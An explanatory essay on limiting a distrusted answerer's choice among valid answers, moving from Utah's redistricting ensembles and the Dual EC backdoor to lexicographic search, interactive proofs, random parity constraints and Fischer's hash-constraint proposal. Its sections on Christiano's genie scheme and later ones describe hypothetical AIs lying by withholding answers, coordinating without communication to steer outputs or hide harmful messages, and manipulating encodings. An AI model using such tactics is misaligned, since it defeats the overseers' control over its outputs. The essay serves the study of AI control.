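Utah's redistricting dispute shows how much depends on the choice of comparison maps. Voters banned partisan gerrymandering in 2018 through Proposition 4. In October 2025, the legislature enacted a new congressional map, Map C, and a law that set the tests for partisan bias. According to The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), the legislature's experts found that Map C passed the tests and the plaintiffs' two maps failed. The plaintiffs replied that in a state like Utah, the tests would reject maps with competitive districts and pass maps with four safe Republican ones. If the plaintiffs were right, the legislature had supplied both the map and tests that suited it.

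In *League of Women Voters of Utah v. Utah State Legislature* (2025), the plaintiffs' expert, Jowei Chen, generated 10,000 maps under Proposition 4's neutral criteria and found that the legislature's Map C was more Republican than over 99 percent of them. Judge Dianna Gibson of the Utah Third Judicial District Court agreed with the plaintiffs, blocked Map C and the legislature's law, and adopted one of the plaintiffs' maps. Map C's rank amounts to at least 6.6 bits of selection. An ensemble of 10,000 maps can't measure much beyond 13 bits, because a more extreme map would be more Republican than all 10,000. *Towards stratified sampling for redistricting plans* (2026) describes such rare events as a persistent challenge for the field.

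The legislature's side also had an ensemble. Its expert, Michael Barber, told the program to split as few counties as possible but left Salt Lake County out of the definition of a county, which he testified was intentional. His maps also allowed some population difference between districts, though his report had described strict equality. Gibson found that only Chen's ensemble followed Proposition 4's criteria in their ranked order. The consultant who drew Map C had precinct-level partisan data on the screen while drawing it, which gave the judge evidence beyond the ensembles.

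Barber's choices were easy to describe once a lawyer asked about them, but other choices are harder to see. *Generalized Sequential Monte Carlo Sampling for Redistricting Simulation* (2026) describes a method that lets researchers state how likely each kind of map should be and exclude some kinds. Other methods leave this unstated. *Free Elections in the Free State* (2025) found that New Hampshire's enacted maps were often outliers, but notes that the distribution its sampling method draws from is unknown. *Parameter Effects in ReCom Ensembles* (2025) compared 315 ensembles from seven states and found that changing the permitted population difference hardly affected the results. This suggests that this part of Barber's design may have mattered less than his treatment of Salt Lake County, though the study still warns that modeling choices can introduce subtle biases.

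The deeper disagreement is about which aims count as part of the rule. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court addressed this for claims of racial discrimination under the Voting Rights Act, in which plaintiffs submit alternative maps to show what the state could have done. The Court held that plaintiffs may not use race in drawing these maps, and that the maps must meet all of the state's legitimate goals, including its political ones. Plaintiffs submit individual maps, but the same requirement would also change the results from an ensemble of randomly sampled maps. If every map in the comparison has to give one party four safe seats, a map drawn to do that no longer stands out, and its measured partisan selection can fall to zero. The National Constitution Center's *The Supreme Court's Callais decision sets new framework for racial gerrymandering* reports that Justice Elena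 Kagan dissented, objecting that race and party preference are often linked and that politicians are free to gerrymander for their party, so the new requirements would let states dilute minority votes without legal consequence.

### Why the same test fails for primes and curves

To test an electoral map, a skeptic needs other valid maps and a way to score them for the suspected purpose. Election results provide the score, so even one map can stand out. Random primes are much easier to generate than random maps, but nobody can score them for a hidden trapdoor without guessing the polynomials. Fried and colleagues searched more than two million primes in real use for poorly hidden trapdoors and found only a few whose special form was already obvious, but they could not rule out well-hidden ones. Auditing an elliptic curve is even harder, because the weakness may be one that only the saboteur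 knows about.

The strongest evidence of a hidden choice in a cryptographic standard came from a leak. Dual EC, a standard method for generating random numbers, came with default elliptic curve points, and the standard did not describe where those points came from. In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden described a US National Security Agency program to influence encryption standards and referred specifically to a backdoor in Dual EC. The US standards agency, NIST, then withdrew its recommendation of the method. The network equipment maker Juniper had generated its own point for Dual EC, but in December 2015 it announced that an attacker had altered its source code to substitute another. A point chosen for a backdoor can look just like one chosen at random, so the evidence in both cases came from documents and code.

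## Can the asker demand the first valid answer in a fixed order?

An asker who can't judge the answerer's motives can try to take away its choice. The asker represents each possible answer as a string of 0s and 1s and accepts only the valid string that comes first in dictionary order. This rule singles out one answer, whatever the answerer prefers. But someone still has to find out which valid answer comes first, and the distrusted answerer may be the only party able to search for it.

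### Searching by prefixes

Suppose that answers have three bits and that the valid ones are 011, 101 and 110. The asker doesn't know this, but can find the first valid answer by asking whether any valid answer starts with certain bits. The asker tries 0 first, and the reply is yes. The reply for 00 is no, so the second bit must be 1. The reply for 010 is also no, so the first valid answer is 011.

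This works only if the replies are true. A single false "no" at the start moves the result to 101, and a second moves it to 110:

| | Truthful replies | One false "no" | Two false "no"s |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | Starts with 0? Yes | Starts with 0? No (false) | Starts with 0? No (false) |
| Second question | Starts with 00? No | Starts with 10? Yes | Starts with 10? No (false) |
| Third question | Starts with 010? No | Starts with 100? No | Starts with 110? Yes |
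| Result | 011 | 101 | 110 |

The asker can rule out a false "yes" by having the checker demand a witness, but a "no" comes with nothing to check. An answerer that wants a particular valid answer can therefore say "no" wherever that answer has a 1 and "yes" wherever it has a 0, giving the answer itself as the witness. The checker will catch a lie only if it leads to an invalid string. For example, a third false "no" would lead to 111, which is invalid. With prefix search alone, the answerer can therefore still choose any of the three valid answers.

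### What does it cost to find the first answer?

Finding the first satisfying assignment of a formula with n variables takes n + 1 questions, each an NP question that may be hard in itself. *The Complexity of Computing Optimal Assignments of Generalized Propositional Formulae*, by Reith and Vollmer, gives a short program for it. The program first asks whether the formula has any satisfying assignment. It then takes each variable in turn, setting it to false if a satisfying assignment remains and to true otherwise.

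Krentel proved in 1988 that finding the first satisfying assignment is complete for a class called OptP. A method for finding it would therefore also solve every problem that a fast program could solve if given correct answers to a series of NP questions, even if each question depended on earlier answers. *Easy and Hard Constraint Ranking in OT* uses Krentel's related result that even deciding whether the final bit of the last satisfying assignment in dictionary order is 0 is complete for a class of yes-or-no questions that contains both NP and coNP.

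A proof in *Unary negation* (2013) shows the source of the difficulty, using a formula whose satisfying assignments describe runs of a program that consults an answerer. The formula can require a witness for every "yes", but it can't rule out a false "no", so some assignments describe incorrect runs. If the variables for the replies come first, the last satisfying assignment in dictionary order has "yes" wherever a "yes" is possible, and so describes the correct run. Finding this assignment therefore requires answering all the program's questions correctly.

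Reith and Vollmer show that a fast program can find the first satisfying assignment without help if every clause has at most two variables, or if the formula is a system of linear equations over 0 and 1. Other types of formula are always satisfied when every variable is true, so anyone can give a valid answer at once, but finding the first one can be as hard as it is for formulas in general.

Circuit designers already use solvers they trust to find first assignments. In *Fast Generation of Lexicographic Satisfiable Assignments* (2016), Petkovska, Mishchenko and colleagues sped up the search by testing half of the undecided variables at once. On standard circuit benchmarks, their program found first assignments in a few milliseconds and was on average 2.4 times faster than a method described by Donald Knuth. The worst case is therefore a poor guide to many everyday problems. But an asker who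 can find the first answer with their own solver doesn't need an untrusted solver.

### Proving that nothing comes earlier

To confirm that 011 is the first valid answer, a checker has to know that no valid answer starts with 00 or 010. In general, it has to rule out one prefix for every 1 in the answer. The claim that no valid answer starts with a given prefix is a coNP-type claim, and nobody knows a short certificate for such claims that works in every case. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the first satisfying assignment is not known to be checkable in polynomial time, and they prove that other ways of singling out a witness are unlikely to be much easier to check. Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023) write in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* that ordinary certificates refuting complex formulas can run to petabytes.

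An interactive proof avoids the long certificate by having the checker ask a series of random questions. The checker does much less work but accepts a small chance of error. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an answerer can use the Sum-Check protocol to prove that a witness comes first, though this takes many rounds.

The three-bit example shows how the protocol catches a false "no". Call the bits x, y and z. The checker turns the rule for valid answers into the polynomial

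(1 − x)yz + x(1 − y)z + xy(1 − z),

which equals 1 for the three valid answers and 0 for the other five strings. Suppose the answerer falsely claims that no valid answer starts with 0. Setting x to 0 leaves yz, so the claim is that yz adds up to 0 over the four settings of y and z. The true total is 1.

The checker asks for the sum over z alone, written as a straight line in y. The true line is y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. Sending it would expose the lie, so the answerer has to send a different line, such as the constant 0. The checker then picks a random number r, working modulo a large prime, and demands proof that the sum at y = r equals the value of the answerer's line there. The true value is r and the claimed value is 0, so the lie goes undetected in this round only if r is 0. Any other false line has at most the same chance, because two different lines cross at most once.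 After a similar round for z, the checker computes the polynomial at a single point and compares the result with the claimed value.

For larger formulas, the protocol takes about one round per variable, while the number of assignments doubles with each added variable. The answerer may still need exponential time. Couillard and colleagues built a tool in which the extra work of proving a result is only proportional to the work of computing it. The checker's running time was negligible, and the chance of error was at most one in ten billion. Repeating the check k times reduces that bound to 10^(−10k).

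Later protocols build on the refutations that ordinary solvers produce. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (2024) gives a protocol with a fast checker. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) reports that an earlier protocol for one restricted kind of refutation took the answerer time proportional to n² times the refutation's length, where n is the number of variables. The 2026 protocol reduces this to linear overhead and handles all resolution refutations, but it needs several answerers. The standard security guarantee for such systems holds even if the answerers agree on a strategy beforehand, as long as they can't communicate during the questioning.

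An interactive proof makes a false "no" very unlikely to pass. The answerer can still refuse to finish the proof, so it keeps one bit of freedom in choosing whether to stay silent.

### Christiano's scheme

Paul Christiano's 2010 scheme doesn't require proof that no valid answer comes earlier in the order. Instead, it tries to deter the answerer, a genie in a bottle, from lying. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, the bottle's owner can either release the genie into another world, from which it can't affect humans, or destroy it. Christiano assumed that the genie cares more about being released than about destroying civilization, and that the owner can conjure new genies at will.

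The first genie must give the filter a proof of the desired theorem of length 1. The filter checks the proof and tells the owner only whether it is valid, always at the ten-minute mark. The owner frees the genie if it succeeds and destroys it if it fails, even if no such proof exists. A new genie then gets the same task for length 2, and so on until one succeeds, perhaps at length ten million. Further genies must supply proofs of that length starting with 0 or with 1, then with each possible next bit, until the owner knows the whole string. The result is the shortest proof the genies could find, and the earliest in dictionary order among those of that length.

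A genie can't fake success, since the filter requires a proof. It can lie only by withholding a proof it could have given, and the penalty is destruction. Christiano concluded that the genie had "exactly zero influence" over which solution came out, in a sense that was hard to formalize. The commenter apophenia objected that a genie can't prove a "no", so it could send bits of its choosing by failing on purpose. The scheme deals with this by punishing every failure, so the owner never has to distinguish a lie from an honest "no".

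This process needs about 20 million questions for a proof of ten million bits. They would take about 380 years if asked one after another at ten minutes each. Christiano sketched a shortcut based on random constraints that would need about 80 questions for a proof a trillion bits long.

### Why Christiano withdrew it

Most of the criticism concerned the genies' motives. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in the comments on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* that the genies could coordinate without communicating, because each could predict what others in its position would do. Another commenter, jsteinhardt, suggested that they might all aim for the first proof in dictionary order that contains a harmful message, and fail whenever success would lead to a different proof.

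The fixed order makes this plan easier, because every genie can work out the same target. In the three-bit example, suppose 101 is the first answer with a harmful message. The first genie would have to withhold 011 and be destroyed for it, but all the later genies could reply truthfully.

Christiano replied that no genie would make this sacrifice, because it would suffer its worst possible fate and nothing the others did later could make up for it. The commenter jimrandomh added that each genie would rather have all of them answer truthfully than have all of them lie, so this was not a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if both cooperate. But nshepperd suggested that the genies might cooperate to free a new AI that served all their goals a little. Christiano agreed that this would break the scheme if the genies valued such a deal enough, and proposed giving them goals that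 no later deal could serve, such as producing one paperclip as soon as possible.

Vladimir Nesov asked why the owner couldn't just request the shortest proof if the genies were so eager to be released. Christiano answered that punishing a lie requires detecting it, whereas in this scheme the owner only has to see whether a valid proof arrived. This is an advantage, but it depends on the genies fearing punishment above everything else.

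Christiano later added to the post that the argument required proving that a rational agent would act in a certain way, which nobody knew how to do. An AI that wants its reward button pressed might hold back if it suspects that it is in a simulation and that the real button will be pressed only if the simulated AI holds back.

Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (April 2012) raises a further difficulty. In its thought experiment, an AI that wants paperclips gets control of a universe because the millionth digit of pi is odd. An AI that wants staples would have won if the digit had been even. Whichever wins, its universe can produce far more of what the loser wants than of what the winner wants. Before learning the digit, both would have gained on average by agreeing that the winner would hand over control. The puzzle is whether the winner should keep an agreement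 it never made. If so, a genie might also sacrifice itself under a deal it would have accepted before knowing whether it would be the one to lose out. Commenters did not settle the puzzle, and some changed their minds more than once.

Christiano replied to Dai that the scheme doesn't work, and that the problem as originally stated was too vague to be a real challenge. The weakness is in the assumption about the genies' motives, not in the filter or the search. The scheme removes their freedom to choose among valid answers if every genie puts its own release first. But genies willing to make sacrifices for one another can still give any valid proof they can find, with one genie destroyed for each false "no".

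### Hiding the proof that an answer is shortest

In the 2010 discussion, Oscar_Cunningham proposed a version that doesn't depend on rewards or punishments. The AI submits a solution together with a proof that no shorter one exists. The filter checks both and prints only the solution. The proof of minimality could contain any number of hidden messages, but nobody would read it. Commenters revived the idea in a 2019 discussion of question-answering AIs. Again, a machine would check that the submitted proof was the shortest, and no human would see the argument that it was. If several solutions are equally short, the AI must also prove that its own comes first among them in a fixed order.

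Demanding the first valid answer would remove the AI's choice among solutions without any assumption about its motives, but the AI may be unable to prove that its answer comes first. Christiano thought that a hundred smart people might prove the Riemann hypothesis in a hundred years, but doubted that they could show their proof was the shortest. Another commenter, Jonathan_Graehl, pointed out that a computer can always determine whether a proof is the shortest by checking every shorter string. He put the practical limit at about 2^70 strings, which corresponds to about a dozen characters in a 64-symbol alphabet.

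Proving that an answer comes first is hard, but anyone with an earlier valid answer can disprove the claim at once. An asker could therefore get partial protection with less work by putting the question to several AIs and keeping the earliest valid answer, as a 2019 commenter suggested for shortest proofs. If even one of them returns the true first answer, the others can't displace it. But similar AIs might all withhold that answer or fail to find it.

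### The first answer the AI can find

Christiano asked for the shortest proof that the AI "can manage to find", which may not be the shortest proof that exists. Suppose the genies in the three-bit example can find 101 within ten minutes but can't find 011. They will honestly fail the first task, and the result will be 101. The owner would see the same replies and get the same result if the first genie had lied. A better AI or a longer time limit could produce a different answer.

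The first answer that exists depends only on the question, the encoding and the order. Petkovska and colleagues use this property in circuit design, where their result stays the same whichever solver they use and however they translate the circuit into clauses. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the search and should get the same string. The first answer an AI can find also depends on the AI's abilities, which the asker may not know and the developers may have shaped. Punishment can give the AI a reason to try its best, but its best answer may still not be the first one that exists.

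### Who chooses the order?

Dictionary order depends on the order in which the bits are compared. Comparing them from left to right makes 011 the first valid answer in the example. Comparing the middle bit first, then the left and right ones, makes it 101, and comparing from right to left makes it 110. Whoever sets the order of the bits can therefore pick any of the three valid answers.

Swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 at chosen positions gives even more control, because it can turn any valid answer into a string of zeros, which always comes first. An AI that translates a plain-English request into a formula may make these choices, and could then steer the result without giving a false reply. The asker should settle the encoding and the order before the answerer can influence them. Even then, people may suspect whoever chose them, as happened with elliptic-curve standards.

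A well-chosen order can also help the asker. Petkovska and colleagues describe a chip-design tool that must correct as many layout violations as possible. Its designers assigned the leading bits to the most serious violations, so the first or last answer in dictionary order gives priority to correcting those.

### When the first answer is a bad one

A fixed order can favor somebody even if nobody meant it to. In the earlier purchasing example, the asker must buy from firm A, firm B or both. Suppose the first bit is 1 if the asker buys from A, and the second is 1 if the asker buys from B. The valid answers are 01, 10 and 11. The first is 01, so the asker always buys only from B, just as if an answerer with a stake in B had chosen. If the bit for B came first, the asker would always buy only from A.

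The first answer may also be dangerous by accident. Christiano acknowledged that the scheme would not help if almost all cures for cancer also wiped out humanity. If the asker ranked all possible answers at random, the chance that the first valid one was harmful would equal the share of valid answers that are harmful. Ordering answers alphabetically or by length is not random, so the risk could be higher or lower.

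Ranking plans by length is especially risky. In gwern's example of the insecure database, the danger came from skipping the work of securing it. A rule that prefers the shortest valid plan favors leaving out every precaution the checker doesn't require. Dictionary order has the same effect if 0 means omitting an optional step. The asker can add the missing precautions to the checker's rule, but only after realizing they are missing. Until then, everyone who asks the same question in the same encoding will get the same unsafe plan.

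## Can the asker add random constraints until one answer is left?

Under a fixed order, every asker gets the same answer, and whoever sets the order may favor a particular one. An asker can instead wait until the question is final and then add random constraints that most valid answers fail. If exactly one valid answer meets them, the answerer can only give that answer or stay silent. If a few do, the answerer can choose only among those.

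### Parity constraints

The usual random constraint is a parity constraint, which requires a random set of bit positions in the answer to hold an even or an odd number of 1s. The asker includes each position with probability one half, then flips a coin to choose even or odd. Suppose again that the valid answers are 011, 101 and 110. If the first two positions must hold an even number of 1s, only 110 is left. If they must hold an odd number, 011 and 101 are left.

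Each valid answer has a 50 percent chance of meeting a random parity constraint, so half of them survive on average, but the number varies. Of the 16 possible constraints on three bits, six leave one valid answer, six leave two, two leave all three and two leave none. For example, a constraint on all three bits is useless here because every valid answer has exactly two 1s, so they all pass or all fail.

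The hardest problems in NP can have anywhere from zero to exponentially many solutions. In *NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions*, Valiant and Vazirani (1986) used random constraints to show that this variation isn't what makes the problems hard. If a fast method could find the solution whenever there is exactly one, a fast randomized method could solve every problem in NP. An asker who narrows a question to one valid answer therefore shouldn't expect that answer to be any easier to find.

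### Why one answer survives

*Lecture 14* (Oliveira, 2022) gives a short proof that the right number of constraints often leaves exactly one answer. Let N be the number of valid answers, and let k be the whole number for which 2^k ≤ N < 2^(k+1). The asker adds k + 2 random parity constraints. Any particular answer meets all of them with probability p = 1/2^(k+2).

Two different answers differ in at least one position, and each constraint includes that position half the time. Knowing that one answer meets a constraint therefore doesn't change the chance that the other does, a property called pairwise independence. If one answer survives, each of the others still has only a chance p of surviving too. The chance that any of them does is less than N × p, which is less than 1/2.

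A particular answer is therefore the only survivor with probability at least p/2. Two answers can't both be the only survivor, so the probability that exactly one answer survives is the sum of these probabilities across the N answers. That sum is at least 2^k × 1/2^(k+3), or 1/8, and is often higher. In the three-bit example, where k is 1, three constraints leave exactly one answer about 29 percent of the time, and two constraints do so 42 percent of the time.

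The asker usually doesn't know k, which could be anything from 0 to the number of variables, n. Oliveira's procedure tries every value and repeats the whole series ten times. This works for Valiant and Vazirani, who only needed to find out whether a solution exists, but not for an asker who distrusts the answerer. An answerer given the whole series could respond to a version with few constraints and choose among nearly all the valid answers.

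The asker could instead guess k at random and use only that version. The guess is right once in n + 1 times, so for a formula with 300 variables the guaranteed chance of isolating an answer falls from 1 in 8 to 1 in 2,408. An asker who knows N to within a factor of two avoids this loss. Dell, Kabanets and colleagues (2011), in *Is Valiant–Vazirani’s Isolation Probability Improvable?*, proved that no method that chooses its constraints without looking at the formula can do much better than guessing, because its guaranteed chance of success is at most proportional to 1/n. A fast method that does look at the formula might do better, but if it succeeded more than two-thirds of the time, every problem in NP would have small circuits that solve it, which Dell and colleagues consider unlikely.

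### Random weights

In 1987, Mulmuley, Vazirani and Vazirani found a way to single out one answer without knowing how many there are. They wanted many processors to search in parallel for a perfect matching, which pairs up all the points in a network. A network can have many perfect matchings, and the processors had to work toward the same one.

One method treats each answer as a set of items chosen from n possible items. Each item gets a random whole-number weight from 1 to m, and an answer's weight is the sum of its items' weights. By the isolation lemma, the lightest valid answer is unique with probability at least 1 − n/m, whatever the valid answers are. If m is 2n, this probability is at least one half.

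The proof in Rao's *Lecture 11 Isolation Lemma and Polynomial Based Constructions* (2011) considers one item x at a time, with the weights of all other items fixed. The lightest valid answer that includes x and the lightest one that leaves it out weigh the same for at most one value of x's weight, called the threshold. The threshold depends only on the other items, so x's random weight equals it with probability at most 1/m. The chance that any of the n items has a weight equal to its threshold is therefore at most n/m. If two valid answers tie for lightest, some item is in one and not in the other, and that item's weight must equal its threshold. So the chance of a tie is also at most n/m.

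*A simple proof of the Isolation Lemma* (Ta-Shma, 2015) improves the bound to (1 − 1/m)^n, or about 61 percent when m is 2n and n is large. The proof first discards any valid answer that contains all the items of another, since it can never be the lightest. It then takes any assignment of weights that doesn't use the weight 1, picks one of the lightest answers, and reduces the weight of each of its items by 1. That answer is now the only lightest one, and different starting assignments always lead to different results. So there are at least as many assignments with a unique lightest answer as there are assignments that don't use the weight 1.

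Choosing the lightest answer can exclude valid answers that matter to the asker. If the valid answers are firm A, firm B and both, "both" can never be the lightest, because it always weighs more than A alone. If the items are optional steps in a plan, the lightest plan always leaves out every precaution the checker doesn't require, as the shortest plan does. The asker can avoid this by giving each item one weight for being included and another for being omitted. "Both" is then the lightest about a quarter of the time, and each firm alone about three-eighths.

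Another problem with random weights is that the checker can't easily confirm that an answer is the lightest, so the answerer could submit the second lightest instead. Parity constraints avoid this problem. If only one valid answer meets them, the checker will reject every other answer, and nobody has to prove that only one is left.

### Christiano's eighty questions

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano used random constraints to speed up the scheme in which genies reveal a proof through yes-or-no questions. At two questions per bit, a trillion-bit proof takes two trillion questions, or about 38 million years at ten minutes each. The faster version takes about 80 questions, or just over 13 hours.

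The owner uses the first 40 or so questions to find the length of the shortest proof. The owner asks whether a genie can find a proof of at most half a trillion bits, then raises or lowers the limit by a quarter of a trillion depending on the reply, and keeps halving the step. Forty halvings are enough because a trillion is about 2^40. The owner uses another 40 questions to find how many random constraints to add so that only one proof of that length is left. For the last question, the filter lets the whole proof through instead of reporting only yes or no.

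Adding random constraints is safe only if they leave the genie with just one proof that can pass the filter. Using the largest number of constraints that some proof can meet doesn't guarantee this. If two proofs are left, the next constraint removes exactly one of them half the time, neither a quarter of the time, and both a quarter of the time. The owner could check by asking for two different proofs that both meet the constraints, and draw new constraints if a genie can supply two such proofs.

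The shortcut still depends on the genies' fear of punishment, the assumption that led Christiano to withdraw the scheme. It also makes a lie more useful. Suppose 2^40 proofs have the right length, so that about 40 constraints are needed. During the search, the asker will ask whether any proof satisfies 32 constraints. If one genie sacrifices itself by falsely answering "no", the search will end at 31 constraints, and the last genie will have about 512 proofs to choose from.

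### Fischer's hash constraint

An asker who only wants to avoid harm doesn't need to narrow the question to a single answer. In *How to safely use an optimizer*, Fischer proposes a random constraint strict enough to remove all the harmful answers but loose enough to leave some valid ones. The asker draws a random hash function that maps each possible answer to one of m values. The checker accepts an answer only if it is valid and its hash value is 0.

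Fischer calls this "proof-of-optimization", after the proof-of-work puzzles in which blockchain computers search for data with a rare kind of hash value. The hash function must make each answer equally likely to get any of the m values and make the values of any two answers independent, but it doesn't have to be cryptographic. Thirty random parity constraints meet both conditions for m = 2^30, so the proposal can work like Valiant and Vazirani's method with fewer constraints.

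Let V be the number of valid answers and H the number of those that are harmful. Each harmful answer survives with probability 1/m, so

chance that any harmful answer survives ≤ H/m.

The number of valid answers that survive is V/m on average. Because of pairwise independence, its variance is the sum of the variances for the separate answers, which is less than V/m. Chebyshev's inequality says that the chance of a result of zero is at most the variance divided by the square of the average. Therefore

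chance that no valid answer survives < (V/m) / (V/m)² = m/V.

Suppose there are 2^40 valid answers, about a trillion, and 2^10 of them are harmful:

| Hash range m | Valid answers left, on average | Chance that a harmful answer is left, at most | Chance that no valid answer is left, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^20 | 1,048,576 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 2^25 | 32,768 | 1 in 32,768 | 1 in 32,768 |
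| 2^30 | 1,024 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 2^35 | 32 | 1 in 33,554,432 | 1 in 32 |

With m = 2^30, the answerer still has about a thousand answers to choose from, or ten bits of freedom. But the chance that any of them is harmful is at most about one in a million, so it hardly matters which one the answerer prefers. Valiant and Vazirani's method for isolating a single answer would use 42 parity constraints. These would reduce the chance of a harmful survivor to at most one in four billion, but they would leave no valid answer at least three times out of four.

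The asker doesn't need to know which answers are harmful, only that they are rare among the valid ones, which gwern disputed. Fischer also suggests that a looser constraint may be enough if the answerer's abilities are limited, because any harmful answer that survives may be too hard for the answerer to find. This assumes that the constraint adds at least as much difficulty to finding harmful answers as to finding harmless ones, which Fischer had not explored in detail.

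Both bounds count answers as strings. If a harmful plan has forty places where either of two synonyms would fit, it counts as 2^40 harmful strings, and a hash range of 2^30 will leave about a thousand versions of it. With parity constraints, the answerer could find one quickly by solving linear equations, at least if the synonyms are equally long. The asker would have to raise m to account for these versions or require a format that leaves no choice of wording.

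### Holding out for an easier constraint

The hash range has to be well above the number of harmful answers and well below the number of valid ones, and the asker may not know either number. Fischer expects a gap of many orders of magnitude between them. In the example, any m between 2^20 and 2^30 keeps both risks to about one in a thousand or less. But if there were only 2^25 valid answers, with a range of 2^30 a valid answer would remain at most 1 time in 32, and the asker would usually get no reply.

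The asker might then be tempted to lower m and try again. Fischer warns that this could be very dangerous, because the answerer may have found an answer and be withholding it in the hope of an easier constraint. Halving m twenty times would lower it from 2^30 to 2^10. At that point, one of the 1,024 harmful answers would survive on average, and the bound would no longer guarantee anything.

Keeping m fixed and drawing a new hash function is safer. Each draw adds at most about one in a million to the risk, so a thousand refusals would bring the total to only about 0.1 percent. New draws don't help if m was too high, because even an honest answerer will keep failing. But if the asker's estimates were right, fewer than one in a thousand draws would leave no valid answer. Several refusals in a row would mean that the estimates were wrong, or that the answerer couldn't find the answers or was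 withholding them.

Fischer proposes putting the question to several answerers and comparing the results, or modifying the answerers according to how they perform. If one returns a valid answer where another returned nothing, the asker knows that an answer existed, though the silent one may simply have failed to find it. Fischer concedes that this remedy could fail if all answerers above some level of ability adopted the same strategy. They might do so without communicating if they all recognized the same class of problems as ones where silence would lead the asker to relax the constraint.

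### How much harder does the search become?

An answerer that can only produce valid answers one at a time and check their hash values will need about m attempts, or about a billion if m is 2^30. A cleverer answerer can use the constraints to guide its search, but random constraints can destroy the structure that made the original problem manageable. Most of the evidence on this comes from satisfiability solvers, because researchers often add random parity constraints to a formula to estimate how many solutions it has. *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026) traces this method back to Valiant and Vazirani.

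Parity constraints are linear equations, so they are easy to solve by themselves, but many solvers handle them badly. The dominant kind of solver tries values until it reaches a contradiction, then adds a clause that rules out the cause. Beame and Sun (2026), in *Extending CDCL to disjunctions of parity equations*, explain that these solvers can produce only one type of proof, called resolution, and that some contradictory sets of parity constraints have no short resolution proofs. Thornton (2026), in *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions*, found that a solver without special parity reasoning could settle only small formulas of this kind within 60 seconds, while a solver with it could settle larger ones.

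Formulas that combine parity constraints with ordinary clauses remain hard even for a solver that can do linear algebra on parities. Dudek, Meel and Vardi (2017), in *The Hard Problems Are Almost Everywhere For Random CNF-XOR Formulas*, tested one such solver, CryptoMiniSat, on random formulas with three variables per clause and added random parity constraints. The solving time grew exponentially with the number of variables, even when the solver could handle the clauses alone and the parities alone in polynomial time. With two clauses and 0.3 parity constraints per variable, the time doubled with about every 29 additional variables. Their fitted curve reaches ten seconds at about 360 variables, and extending it to 1,000 variables gives nearly a year and a half.

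The growth was fastest near the point where adding more constraints usually leaves no solution. This is a problem for isolation, because an asker who wants one surviving answer has to add almost exactly that many constraints. Fischer's scheme can stop earlier, where the growth is slower, but Dudek and colleagues still found exponential growth with half as many parity constraints. Using fewer variables in each constraint didn't reliably help, and in one range it made things worse. They suspect the cause is that parity constraints scatter the solutions, so a solver can't get from one to another by small changes. These results are all for random formulas, which lack the regularities that solvers exploit in practical problems.

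In *Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains*, Shaw and Meel (2025) used 3,119 benchmark problems, many of them far more structured. They included a problem only if a standard solver had found a solution within five seconds. Their program, pact, estimates the number of solutions by adding hash constraints, and it finished within an hour on 456 of the problems (14.6 percent). An asker who wants only one answer has an easier task, because pact has to find up to about 70 solutions at a time and repeat the process dozens of times.

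The type of hash made a large difference. With parity constraints, pact succeeded 456 times, compared with only 33 and 40 times with two hashes based on multiplication. It did better with parity constraints even though it needed more of them, partly because it could use CryptoMiniSat's parity reasoning. An asker should therefore choose a hash that suits the answerer's methods.

Large problems can also remain solvable after random constraints are added. In *Scalable Counting of Minimal Trap Spaces and Fixed Points in Boolean Networks* (2025), a study of a type of model used in biology, two counters based on random constraints solved 438 and 429 instances of one task, while three exact counters solved between 236 and 333. On a related task, one of the random-constraint counters handled models with up to 4,000 variables, while two exact tools reached 321. These results compare ways of counting,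 so they don't show how much the constraints slow down the search for one answer.

Solvers are also getting better at parity reasoning. Beame and Sun's solver, Xorcle, can branch on whole parity equations and learn new clauses made of them. On a set of cryptography problems, it solved more than any other solver they tested, including CryptoMiniSat. It also solved several families of formulas that have no short resolution proofs, in time that appeared to grow polynomially. CryptoMiniSat still struggles with some of these.

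Thornton tried to improve the constraints instead of the solver. A few sample solutions can reveal parities that are the same for every valid answer, like the parity of all three bits in the earlier example, and the program then avoids them. This makes a draw less likely to leave far too many answers or none. An untrusted answerer who supplied the samples could influence which bits the constraints cover. If the asker flipped the even-or-odd coins afterward, each harmful answer would still survive a single draw with probability 1/m, so the bound on harm would hold for that draw. But misleading samples could cause more draws to leave no valid answer, and every new draw would add to the risk.

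## Can chance choose among many valid answers?

Random constraints make the answerer's search harder, so an asker may prefer to leave the question unchanged, request a thousand different valid answers, check them all, and pick one at random. The answerer can't predict which one the asker will use.

### Drawing from a supplied list

Suppose a question has 2^40 valid answers, about 1.1 trillion, and one in a million of them is harmful. If the thousand answers on the list were a fair sample, a random draw from the list would pick a harmful answer one time in a million. But there are about 1.1 million harmful answers, enough to fill a thousand such lists, so an answerer can list only harmful answers and guarantee that the draw picks one.

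If H valid answers are harmful and the list has L different entries, at most H of the entries can be harmful. Therefore

chance of harm ≤ H/L.

This guarantees nothing until L is larger than H. To reduce the risk to one in a thousand, the asker would need a list of 1.1 billion answers. Requiring the answerer to name a thousand answers instead of one only reduces its freedom from 40 bits to 30, by the worst-case measure.

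A short list does help if there are very few harmful answers. If there were only ten, picking at random from a list of a thousand would carry at most a 1 percent risk of choosing one. But the answerer could fill the list with rewordings of a single harmful plan.

### Drawing from the whole valid set

A neutral draw gives every valid answer the same chance, including those the answerer would never mention. Guessing at random and keeping the first valid guess would do this, but it would take about 2^240 guesses for a formula with 300 variables and 2^60 satisfying assignments.

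A solver that makes its choices at random is much faster, but it can favor some answers. Suppose the asker must buy from firm A, firm B or both. The solver picks one firm at random, flips a coin to decide whether to buy from it, and flips again for the other firm if the rule still allows either choice. "Both" then comes up a quarter of the time and each firm alone three-eighths of the time, instead of a third each.

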